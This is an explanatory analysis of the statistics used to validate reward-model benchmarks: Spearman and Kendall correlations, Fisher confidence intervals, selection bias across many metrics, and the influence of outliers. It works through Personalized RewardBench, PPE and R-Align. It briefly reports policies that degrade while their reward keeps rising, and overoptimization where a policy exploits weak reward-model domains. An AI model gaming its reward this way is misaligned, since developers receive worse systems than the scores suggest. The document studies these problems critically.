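The table lists the average accuracy over the benchmark's three subject areas and the ranks that follow from the published scores. The last two columns contain the squared differences from the static rank.

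| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Static rank | Best-of-N rank | PPO rank | d², best-of-N | d², PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

For six models, ρ = 1 − Σd²/35. The squared rank differences sum to 26 for best-of-N and 22 for PPO, which gives the published values of 0.2571 and 0.3714.

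Six models have 720 possible orders. According to the counts in OEIS, 237 of them give a ρ of at least 0.2571 and 179 give at least 0.3714. A benchmark with no predictive value would therefore match or exceed the observed ρ of 0.2571 for best-of-N in 33% of cases, and the observed 0.3714 for PPO in 25%. Both coefficients are far below the critical value of 0.886, but they don't show that the benchmark is useless, because a study with six models would rarely reach significance even if the true ρ were 0.5.

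The comparison with other benchmarks is equally uncertain. Two older sets of personalised preferences, derived from Chatbot Arena and the PRISM dataset, both had a ρ of 0.0857 for best-of-N. For PPO they had 0.0286 and 0.1429. Chance alone would produce a ρ of at least 0.0857 in 46% of cases, so the older sets' results are as unremarkable as the new benchmark's. The best-of-N gap between the new benchmark and the older sets corresponds to a difference of 6 in Σd². Swapping two adjacent models in one benchmark's ranking can produce that difference if they are three places apart in the downstream ranking. The abstract nevertheless describes the correlation as "significantly higher" than that of the existing benchmarks.

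The best-of-N and PPO rankings in *Personalized RewardBench* differ only in the order of the 3B and 8B Skywork models. That one swap accounts for the whole increase from 0.2571 to 0.3714, which the paper presents as evidence that the benchmark's advantage grows under PPO. Because the two downstream rankings are almost identical, the PPO result adds little independent confirmation of the best-of-N result.

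#### The other rank measures

The paper reports three further measures, all of which give more weight to the top of the ranking:

| Measure | Downstream method | New benchmark | Chatbot Arena set | PRISM set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | Best-of-N | 0.9180 | 0.6586 | 0.7016 |
| NDCG | PPO | 0.9265 | 0.6573 | 0.7029 |
| RBO | Both | 0.5732 | 0.3732 | 0.3732 |
| Weighted τ | Best-of-N | 0.3409 | −0.0736 | 0.0170 |
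| Weighted τ | PPO | 0.4793 | −0.1491 | 0.0925 |

A random order of six models scores about 0.70 on average on NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), the measure with the most impressive-looking results. The two rival benchmarks therefore performed about as well as chance on it. In the paper's version, the best downstream model is worth 2⁶ − 1 = 63 points, and the others are worth 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The measure divides each model's points by a number that grows as the model falls in the benchmark's ranking, adds the results, and divides the sum by the highest possible sum.

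The new benchmark's values exceed 0.9 only because it ranked the best downstream model, the 7B InternLM2, first. Any ranking that does so scores at least 0.898, whatever the order of the other five models, while the rest score at most 0.875. A random ranking puts the best model first one time in six, and the rankings that do average 0.944, which is higher than the new benchmark's actual scores.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top one, top two, top three and so on of the two lists, giving each successive comparison less weight. A matching first place adds 0.2 to the score, which is exactly the gap between the new benchmark and its rivals. With the paper's settings, the maximum score for six models is 0.738.

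Weighted τ is a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to pairs near the top. The five pairs that include the first-ranked model make up 45% of the total weight, and the new benchmark orders all five correctly. Of the ten pairs among the other models, it orders only four correctly for best-of-N and five for PPO. All three measures are therefore high largely because the benchmark ranks the best model first. Identifying the best model is useful to a developer, but a random ranking would do so with probability one in six, so one success is weak evidence that the benchmark can do it again.

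#### What the Wilson intervals cover

In an appendix, the researchers defend their use of only six models, arguing that each accuracy comes from about a thousand answer pairs per subject area. They calculate a 95% Wilson interval for each accuracy and conclude that the rankings are robust and not due to random variation.

A Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If a reward model orders a share p of m pairs correctly, the interval is

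[p + z²/(2m) ± z √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

For the 1B Skywork model in the arts area, p is 0.624 and the interval runs from 0.589 to 0.658. The interval covers only item noise, not model sampling error, because its formula includes the number of pairs, m, but not the number of reward models, n.

The intervals do not firmly establish the static ranking either. In the lifestyle area, the intervals of five of the six models all include the range from 0.690 to 0.701. A paired comparison might separate the reward models better because they judged the same pairs, but the 1B and 3B Skywork models are only 0.1 percentage points apart on average.

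The intervals do not capture all the variation. In a separate check of whether rewording the answers matters, *Personalized RewardBench* lists accuracies for the same six reward models on the original answers. The 8B Skywork model averages 62.0% there and 68.5% in the main results, a difference about twice the half-width of its Wilson intervals. With this second set of accuracies, ρ for best-of-N would be 0.43 instead of 0.26, and ρ for PPO would stay at 0.37.

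The downstream scores have no intervals. In best-of-N, the models in third, fourth and fifth place scored 0.190, 0.190 and 0.187, so their order could easily change with new questions. The PPO results vary much more. The policy trained with the 8B Skywork model scored 0.361 in the lifestyle area, but 0.043 and 0.022 in the other two. Two of the six policies ended up with a lower average than the untrained model. The researchers set the penalty for drifting from the starting policy to zero, which may have contributed to this instability. Repeated training runs would show how much of the PPO ranking is due to luck in training.

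## Confidence intervals by formula, and picking the best of many metrics

A confidence interval gives the range of population correlations compatible with the observed coefficient. The interval formulas for Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ need only the coefficient and the number of reward models, so readers can calculate an interval when a paper reports a coefficient without one.

### The Fisher transformation

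No coefficient can exceed 1, which makes the error of a high coefficient lopsided. If the population value is 0.8, a small panel can overshoot it by at most 0.2 but can undershoot it by much more. The formulas handle this with the same transformation as the power calculation above:

z = atanh(ρ) = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

The transformation stretches the scale near 1 and −1, and the errors of z are roughly normal. To obtain a 95% interval, one transforms the coefficient, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts both limits back with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed this for Pearson's r in 1925. The standard error of z depends on the coefficient:

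- Pearson's r: 1/√(n − 3)
- Spearman's ρ: √[(1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)]
- Kendall's τ: √[0.437/(n − 4)]

The formula for τ comes from Fieller, Hartley and Pearson (1957), *Tests for rank correlation coefficients. I*. They also proposed one for ρ, √[1.06/(n − 3)], but it makes the intervals too narrow when the correlation is high. The formula above for ρ is an improvement by Bonett and Wright (2000), from *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*. The R package statpsych has a function, documented under *Confidence interval for a Spearman correlation*, that computes a Fisher interval directly from two columns of scores.

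Suppose a study of ten reward models finds ρ = 0.8. Then z is 1.099 and its standard error is √(1.32/7) = 0.434. The limits on the transformed scale are 0.247 and 1.950, and tanh converts them to 0.24 and 0.96. The interval extends 0.56 below the observed value and 0.16 above it.

| Models (n) | Observed ρ = 0.8 | Observed ρ = 0.5 | Observed τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 to 0.99 | −0.73 to 0.97 | −0.54 to 0.96 |
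| 6 | −0.20 to 0.98 | −0.57 to 0.94 | −0.22 to 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.09 to 0.97 | −0.36 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.18 to 0.97 | −0.29 to 0.88 | 0.11 to 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.24 to 0.96 | −0.23 to 0.87 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.42 to 0.94 | −0.05 to 0.82 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.78 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.24 to 0.69 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 113 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.67 |

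With ten reward models, an observed ρ of 0.8 is compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. Even with 20 models, the confidence interval is more than 0.4 wide. According to Bonett and Wright, an interval no wider than 0.3 requires 35 models if the expected ρ is 0.8, and 111 if it is 0.5.

The formulas give wide intervals for the small studies discussed earlier. With nine reward models, *PRMB*'s ρ of 0.700 has an interval from −0.03 to 0.94, and the 0.633 it reports for RewardBench 2 has one from −0.13 to 0.93. The ρ of 0.257 in *Personalized RewardBench*, from six models, has an interval from −0.71 to 0.89. The r of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found with 113 reward models has a much narrower interval, from 0.82 to 0.91, if those models count as independent.

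### Where the formulas fail

Almost all published panels are smaller than the samples on which statisticians have checked these formulas. Bonett and Wright tested theirs by simulation, drawing 20,000 random samples for each combination of sample size and true correlation, and their smallest samples had 20 pairs. For true correlations up to 0.9, the 95% interval contained the true value in 95.0% to 95.8% of samples. At a true ρ of 0.95 and 20 pairs, it did so in 94.0% of samples, compared with 89.5% for the older formula.

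For the other two coefficients, Bonett and Wright cite earlier researchers. One recommended using the Fisher interval for Pearson's r only with at least 25 pairs, and others found that the interval for τ works reasonably well with more than ten. A panel of nine is smaller than all these sample sizes, so its intervals are rough guides and their second decimal means little. For example, the interval for *PRMB*'s ρ of 0.700 just includes zero, although the correlation is just significant by the exact count of orders.

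The formulas fail when there are very few models or when the correlation is close to 1 or −1. Two rankings of five models can easily agree perfectly, in which case z is infinite and there is no interval. The standard error for ρ requires at least four models, and the one for τ requires at least five. The approximation for τ is accurate only when τ is below 0.8 in absolute value, and the one for ρ only when ρ is below 0.95.

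Ties cause a different problem. The theory assumes two normally distributed variables, or any variables with the same ranks, and such data have no ties. Published accuracies often have them because papers round. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, notes that formula-based intervals for ρ perform well with continuous data but less well with ordinal data, in which many values coincide. The formula for τ applies to the version without a tie correction, so using it for τ-b adds another approximation.

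Pearson's r is more fragile because its interval depends on the shape of the score distributions. Heavy tails can seriously distort the interval when the two variables are really correlated. Bonett and Wright recommend rank correlations where normality is doubtful, as it is for reward model panels, which often include one or two models far from the rest.

### Nine reward models in Preference Proxy Evaluations

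Frick and colleagues ran a Chatbot Arena experiment with nine DPO policies and 12,190 human votes as part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The experiment is a good test case because they published the scores for every reward model.

PPE has two sets of static tests. The first consists of 16,038 earlier votes by Chatbot Arena users, and a reward model has to pick the answer that the user preferred. The second uses questions with checkable solutions from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). For each question, a language model wrote 32 answers. The researchers dropped most questions that the model almost always or almost never solved. They then drew five pairs per question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The mean correctness accuracy is the share of pairs in which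 the reward model prefers the correct answer, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Reward model | Mean accuracy | Static rank | Arena rating | Downstream rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 0.69 | 1 | 1216 | 1 | 0 |
| Athene 8B | 0.62 | 4 | 1209 | 2 | 4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.60 | 8 | 1204 | 3 | 25 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 0.64 | 2 | 1200 | 4 | 4 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.61 | 6 | 1189 | 5 | 1 |
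| Skywork 8B | 0.61 | 6 | 1176 | 6 | 0 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.56 | 9 | 1173 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.63 | 3 | 1173 | 7.5 | 20.25 |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.61 | 6 | 1172 | 9 | 9 |

Frick and colleagues report the accuracies and ratings but not ρ or τ for these two columns, so the values below are calculated from their figures. Pearson's correlation of the midranks gives ρ = 0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.87. Of the 36 pairs of reward models, 22 are concordant, ten are discordant, three are tied in accuracy and one is tied in rating, so τ-b = 12/√(33 × 35) = 0.35, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.74.

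The ρ of 0.44 is well below the critical value of 0.700 for nine models. The confidence interval includes both negative correlations, in which case a developer would do better to ignore the benchmark, and correlations high enough to make the benchmark very useful.

Even the value of 0.44 is uncertain. Three accuracies are tied at 0.61 only because the paper rounds to two decimals, and depending on their true order, ρ could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.50. The human votes also do not settle the order of the last four policies, and a different order could make ρ as low as 0.29 or as high as 0.59.

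These four policies are also rated slightly below the starting policy, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is rated 1178. The gap is too small to show that training made them worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. The downstream ranking therefore mostly separates five reward models that seem to have helped from four that did not, and much of the remaining order is uncertain.

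Pearson's r on the same two columns is higher, at 0.60, because the reward models with the highest and lowest accuracy lie far from the others. Its interval is −0.10 to 0.90.

### The headline correlation of 0.77

Frick and colleagues report in their conclusion that PPE has a 77% Pearson correlation with downstream performance, "significantly improving upon previous work". They do not say there which metric gives this correlation. With nine reward models, an r of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. If the figure is a correlation of ranks, which is unclear from the paper, the interval is 0.11 to 0.96.

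Both intervals exclude zero, so this is better evidence than the result for mean correctness accuracy, but the lower limits still correspond to a weak relationship. The intervals also assume that the researchers chose one metric before they saw the results, but they ran the experiment to find out which of many metrics correlates best.

The "previous work" is RewardBench, whose scores PPE found to be negatively correlated with the ratings. But PPE chose its nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Choosing them this way leaves little variation in those scores, which tends to push their correlation with anything else towards zero, where chance can easily make it negative. PPE's own metrics did not have this disadvantage.

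Besides the small panel and the single starting policy, Frick and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations. They caution that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model than DPO does, or suffer more from overoptimization, so they ask for future experiments with other training methods. They also see a real possibility that developers will train reward models on the benchmark's data, which would raise scores without improving the models. They can counter this by collecting new votes and adding new benchmarks. They do not list the uncertainty of the correlations or the number of metrics they compared as limitations.

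The static votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all come from Chatbot Arena. This probably makes accuracy on the votes a better predictor of the ratings, and the correlation could be lower for a developer whose users have different preferences from Chatbot Arena's.

### "Spearman" as the name of a static metric

PPE's tables have columns headed "Spearmanr" and "Kendalltau", with values as high as 95. These are two more static metrics, with a separate value for each reward model. They do not show how well PPE predicts downstream quality.

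The 16,038 votes compare answers from 20 language models. A reward model's choices between these answers imply one ranking of the language models, and the human votes imply another. The static metric "Spearman" is the correlation between the two rankings, multiplied by 100, and measures how well a reward model ranks language models. To find out whether this ability matters for training, Frick and colleagues correlated the nine Spearman values with the nine Arena ratings and found almost no relationship (ρ = 0.12, calculated from the published scores).

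The metrics can rank the same model very differently. The 27B Skywork model has the highest "Spearman" score of the nine reward models, at 95.49, and the lowest accuracy on individual votes, at 56.62%. This is possible because errors on single answers partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The policy trained with it was among the bottom four. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post about the benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be suited to choosing a reward model for training, and "Spearman" to choosing a judge for ranking models.

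### Why the best of many coefficients is too high

Frick and colleagues measure 12 metrics across 12 domains. Their main comparison covers five metrics on each of five benchmarks with checkable solutions, and seven metrics on each of seven categories of votes. That makes 25 + 49 = 74 correlations, excluding averages, and all of them use the same nine Arena ratings.

The highest of many coefficients tends to be too high, because the metric that comes first usually does so partly by luck. With nine reward models and normally distributed scores, a metric with no predictive value has a probability of p = 0.0076 of reaching an r of 0.77 or more. The probability that at least one of k independent metrics of this kind does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

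| Useless metrics compared (k) | Median of the highest r | Chance that at least one reaches 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.72 | 32% |
| 74 | 0.76 | 43% |

PPE's metrics are far from independent. For example, accuracy on all votes and accuracy on easy prompts rank the nine reward models in exactly the same order. The 74 correlations therefore offer fewer chances for a lucky result than 74 independent ones would, so the last row overstates the problem. The equivalent number of independent metrics is unknown. If it were ten, a useless set of metrics would produce at least one correlation of 0.77 or higher about one time in 14.

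The metrics probably have some value, but picking the best one exaggerates the value of good metrics too. Suppose ten metrics all have a true r of 0.5. On the transformed scale this is 0.549, with a standard error of 1/√6 = 0.408. The highest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, which gives 0.549 + 1.54 × 0.408 = 1.18, or an r of about 0.83. If the metrics shared three quarters of their error variance, the highest r would still be about 0.70. In both cases the researchers would report one metric as the best, although all ten are equally good.

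The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to allow for selection. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, each interval must be a 99.5% interval, and the one for 0.77 widens to −0.13 to 0.97. For 74 comparisons, it would be −0.35 to 0.98. The correction is too strict for overlapping metrics, so a fair interval lies between these and the original 0.22 to 0.95.

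#### Which domains predict best

The table recalculates ρ for each domain from the published scores. It covers only accuracy and uses the same downstream ranking for every domain.

| Accuracy on questions with checkable solutions | ρ | Accuracy on human votes | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.81 | Maths prompts | 0.40 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 0.43 | Coding prompts | 0.79 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.01 | Instruction-following prompts | 0.37 |
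| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.23 | Hard prompts | 0.78 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.05 | Easy prompts | 0.67 |
| Mean of the five | 0.44 | Similar answers | 0.79 |
| | | All votes | 0.67 |

Frick and colleagues conclude that maths is the best single benchmark domain for predicting the ratings, and MATH does have the highest ρ in the table. But if skill at judging maths were the reason, accuracy on the maths prompts in the human votes should also predict the ratings well, and it ranks second to last there. Coding has the opposite pattern, with a high ρ for the votes and a middling one for the benchmark. There may be good reasons for these differences, since users do not always prefer the correct answer, but with nine reward models, luck is an equally plausible explanation. This result is therefore not a good reason for a developer to pick a reward model by its MATH score.

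The researchers also tried different ways of combining six of the vote categories. They rescaled the scores in each category to the same mean and spread, then took a chosen quantile of each reward model's six scores. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 with a low quantile, which scores a reward model by its weaker categories. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit, during training, any domain where the reward model is weak. This explanation is plausible, and they saw the same trend for nearly every metric. However, the metrics all share one set of nine ratings, so a chance pattern in those ratings could appear in many of them at once. The quantile is also one more setting that the researchers adjusted while looking at the results.

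#### Fixed metrics and held-out panels

Selection bias disappears if researchers name one metric before they see the downstream scores. They can still calculate the others if they present them as exploratory. For PPE, accuracy on all votes would have been an obvious choice. Its ρ is 0.67, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the best vote categories and 0.81 for MATH.

The alternative is to choose the best metric on one set of reward models and estimate its correlation on a second, held-out set. Luck that helped a metric on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the new estimate is not inflated. The second set should not include models closely related to those in the first, because they may repeat the same results.

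Splitting the nine PPE models to create a held-out set would not work, because with only four models in the second set, an r of 0.77 would have an interval from −0.74 to 0.99. A held-out test would need newly trained policies. Frick and colleagues have already published static scores for five further scorers that they did not use to train policies: two Starling models, Eurus 7B, the 1.8B InternLM2 and a baseline that prefers longer answers. Training a policy with each would create a first held-out set, but with five points, even a ρ of 0.8 would have an interval from −0.46 to 0.99.

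Large best-of-N panels are better suited to choosing a metric on some reward models and testing it on others. Researchers could randomly split the 113 reward models of Malik and colleagues, choosing a metric on 56 and testing it on the other 57. A ρ of 0.8 in the second half would have a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.89, with no need to correct for picking the best of many metrics. For training experiments, the easiest option is to treat PPE's findings as predictions. The next team that trains policies with a new set of reward models can name accuracy in the weakest categories as its metric in advance, and its result will be a fair test of PPE's 0.80 correlation.

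## How much one reward model can change the result

In a panel of five reward models, one misplaced model can lower a rank correlation from 1 to 0. A confidence interval does not show whether this has happened, because it depends only on the coefficient and the number of models. It is therefore worth knowing how far one model can move a coefficient and checking whether one did so in a given study.

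### The largest effect of one model

Suppose a static metric orders n reward models perfectly, except that the model it puts first produces the worst policy. That model has a rank difference of n − 1. Each of the other n − 1 models is one place higher downstream than in the static ranking, so each has a difference of 1. The squared differences sum to (n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1), and the formula for Spearman's ρ gives

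ρ = 1 − 6n(n − 1)/[n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6/(n + 1)

For Kendall's τ, the misplaced model belongs to n − 1 pairs, and all of them are discordant. Turning a concordant pair into a discordant one lowers the numerator by 2, so

τ = 1 − 2(n − 1)/[n(n − 1)/2] = 1 − 4/n

| Models (n) | ρ with one model moved from first to last | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
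| 113 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

If a metric orders ten reward models correctly except that it ranks the first one last, ρ is well below its critical value of 0.648, but τ is still above its critical value of 0.511. Both correlations fall much less if the first model drops four places instead of nine, with ρ at 0.88 and τ at 0.82.

The same two fractions apply when the other models are not in perfect order. Suppose a panel has a coefficient ρ₀ and one more model brings it to n models. The new ρ is highest if the added model is last in both lists (or first in both), because it then adds nothing to the squared differences. It is lowest if the model is first in one list and last in the other. The limits are

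highest ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(n − 2)/(n + 1)

lowest ρ = −1 + (1 + ρ₀)(n − 2)/(n + 1)

The distance between them is always 6/(n + 1). For τ the corresponding distance is 4/n.

A simulation in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) is consistent with these limits. Its 200 data points had a ρ of 0.222, and adding one point anywhere on a wide grid kept ρ between 0.204 and 0.233. If nine reward models had the same ρ, adding a tenth could move it to as low as −0.11 or as high as 0.43.

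### Why ranks give limited protection

Pearson's r has no comparable safeguard. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) uses influence functions to measure how much a small amount of contamination at a given point changes a correlation estimate. The influence function for Pearson's r is unbounded, so a point can matter more the further it lies from the rest. Converting the scores to ranks removes this sensitivity to distance.

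Converting scores to ranks does not correct the position of a misplaced model, and in a small panel that position can be far from the right one. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) summarises work by the statisticians Croux and Dehon on worst-case outliers. These outliers had little effect on Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ when they made up 1% of the data. At 5% the effects were appreciable, though smaller for τ. One model is 5% of a panel of twenty and 11% of a panel of nine. The usual description of Spearman's ρ as robust to outliers therefore does not apply to most validation studies of reward models.

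An outlier can also raise a rank correlation. If six models have a ρ of zero, adding a seventh that ranks last in both lists raises ρ to 0.375. The increase can be much larger with Pearson's r, since two distant clusters of points always lie close to a line.

Machine translation researchers met this problem earlier, when they tested automatic quality metrics against human ratings of translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the results of a 2019 competition. Across 22 English–German systems, the YiSi-2 metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings, but without the two worst systems the correlation was −0.01. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one bad system a very high score, and removing that system changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. For German–English, two other metrics correlated perfectly with the ratings of the systems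 ranked second to fifth, but replacing the fifth system with the first changed the correlation to −1.

### The seven reward models in R-Align

*R-Align* reports one of the largest gaps between two static metrics in the reward model literature. Its generative reward models write out their reasons before they pick the better of two answers. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. However, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even though its reward kept rising.

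The researchers then had the language model Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of answers and judge whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that did not match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The paper's Fidelity Score is the share of all pairs in which the reward model chooses the right answer and gives reasons that match the reference.

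For the downstream test, each reward model provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward was +1 when the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a fixed reference answer, and −1 otherwise. The downstream score is the policy's average over eight benchmarks in maths, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation. The paper reports that this score has a correlation of 0.366 with plain label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with the Fidelity Score on HelpSteer3. It concludes that label accuracy has weak predictive power.

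The legend of the scatter plot lists seven reward models, though the text does not give the number. Two are untrained Qwen3 models. Two labelled RLVR were trained with a reward for correct choices alone, and two labelled R-Align were rewarded only if their choices were correct and their reasons matched. The seventh is RRM-32B.

The paper gives the downstream averages of the first six reward models but not that of RRM-32B. Only two values for the missing average would produce the reported 0.366: 71.8 and 54.8. A policy that got worse could not have averaged 71.8, leaving 54.8, which also fits the plot of RRM-32B's training run, where the vertical axis runs from 54 to 59.

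| Reward model | Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Fidelity Score on HelpSteer3 (%) | Downstream average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align 14B | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| R-Align 8B | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| RLVR 14B | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| RLVR 8B | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | 54.8 (inferred) |

The policy averaged 53.9 before training. The "collapse" with RRM-32B was therefore a fall from a level reached earlier in training, and the policy probably still finished slightly above 53.9.

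The paper computes five other coefficients from the same downstream averages, and the inferred value reproduces four of them to three decimals or within rounding. The exception is the Fidelity Score on RewardBench 2, where the calculation gives 0.89 and the paper reports 0.924. The published scores contain no obvious error that would explain the difference.

### The result without RRM-32B

The "reported r" column below comes from the paper. The other coefficients are recalculated from its published scores, using 54.8 as the downstream average of RRM-32B. Any average that ranks RRM-32B last gives the same values of ρ.

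| Benchmark and metric | Reported r | r, seven models | r without RRM-32B | ρ, seven models | ρ without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, label accuracy | 0.366 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer3, Fidelity Score | 0.947 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| RewardBench 2, label accuracy | 0.382 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| RewardBench 2, Fidelity Score | 0.924 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
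| PPE-Preference, label accuracy | 0.220 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| PPE-Preference, Fidelity Score | 0.963 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On HelpSteer3, leaving out RRM-32B shrinks the gap in Pearson's r from 0.58 to 0.08 and gives label accuracy the higher rank correlation instead of the Fidelity Score. Label accuracy ranks this failed model third of seven, which lowers ρ for an otherwise fairly good ranking, while the Fidelity Score ranks it last, which raises ρ as much as any seventh model could.

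The reversal does not show that label accuracy is the better predictor, because with six models, ρ values of 0.81 and 0.71 are indistinguishable, and neither reaches the critical value of 0.886. The reversal also does not extend to the other benchmarks. The two metrics have similar correlations on RewardBench 2, and the Fidelity Score's correlation is still clearly higher on PPE-Preference. All three comparisons use the same downstream averages, so they are not independent tests, but the HelpSteer3 result alone would understate the evidence for the Fidelity Score.

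The size of the gap also depends on when the researchers measured RRM-32B's policy, because the policy's quality was falling. If they had stopped earlier and found an average of 57, the two values of r on HelpSteer3 would have been 0.58 and 0.92. If the average had fallen to 40, the values of r would have been −0.01 and 0.81. In both cases, ρ would still be 0.49 and 0.82.

### Whether to keep the failed model

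Leaving out RRM-32B because it is extreme could be a mistake. Developers want a static metric partly to warn them about reward models that ruin a policy. RRM-32B is the only clear example in the panel, and label accuracy missed this failure, which the Fidelity Score is meant to catch.

The Fidelity Score also predicts RRM-32B's downstream average more closely than label accuracy does. A straight line fitted to the Fidelity Scores and downstream averages of the other six models predicts 56.2 for RRM-32B, 1.4 points above its inferred average of 54.8. The corresponding line for label accuracy predicts 59.7, which is 4.9 points above the inferred average.

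The paper also has evidence that does not involve RRM-32B. At each size, the R-Align and RLVR models started from the same model, and their label accuracies on HelpSteer3 differ by less than one point. The R-Align models have much higher Fidelity Scores, and the policies trained with them scored 2.1 points higher at 8B and 2.3 points higher at 14B. These controlled comparisons are easier to interpret than the correlation, but they support the training method, because it rewards almost exactly what the Fidelity Score measures. They don't show whether the score can rank reward models from other developers.

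Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested a similar idea in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Their metric, rationale consistency, is the share of a human annotator's reasons that a reward model also gives, with each of the model's reasons counted at most once. They trained two reward models from the same 30-billion-parameter base model, one only to choose correctly and the other also to give matching reasons. Policies trained with the second scored higher on Arena-Hard v2, with 69.1% versus 62.0% on creative writing and 21.2% versus 19.1% on hard prompts, though the intervals for the latter overlap.

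This makes it more plausible that a reward model's reasons matter for training. But the second reward model was also more accurate, at 82.0% compared with 75.7% on JudgeBench and 87.1% compared with 84.9% on RM-Bench. The policy may therefore be better because of better choices as well as better reasons, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

A stronger objection to counting RRM-32B as confirmation in *R-Align* is that doing so counts one observation twice. The researchers saw its policy deteriorate, examined the reward model's reasons to find out why, and built the Fidelity Score around what they found. A metric designed to explain one model's failure will naturally rank that model last. Even a metric with no predictive value would rank it last one time in seven.

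Mathur and colleagues offer a useful rule for deciding which systems count as outliers. They look only at the human ratings, which correspond to the downstream scores here, and calculate

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

where s stands for the ratings and MAD is the median absolute deviation. They then remove any system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. Medians are preferable to the usual mean and standard deviation because an outlier distorts the latter. The rule deliberately ignores how well a system fits the metric under test, because a system with a large metric error is important evidence against the metric.

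For the seven *R-Align* averages, the median is 59.1 and the MAD is 1.48, which puts RRM-32B 2.9 MADs below the median. The rule flags RRM-32B, but would not have done so if its average had been above 55.4. With so few models, the cut-off depends on one or two of them.

A flag of this kind is a reason to report the coefficient both with and without the flagged model. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before computing r, but they also warn against reporting only the result without them. In their Gujarati–English data, most metrics scored a poor system too highly, and removing that system hid the error. A study that compares two metrics should evaluate both on the same models. It would be unfair to keep RRM-32B when evaluating label accuracy and drop it when evaluating the Fidelity Score. A model should be excluded entirely only for a reason that does not depend on the result,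 such as a software fault in its training run.

### What would settle the question

The most useful additional data would come from more reward models that fail. If three of twelve reward models ruined their policies and the Fidelity Score ranked exactly those three at the bottom, the probability of a useless metric doing the same by chance would be 1 in 220. Repeating the training run with RRM-32B would also help, because it would show whether that reward model reliably causes the failure.

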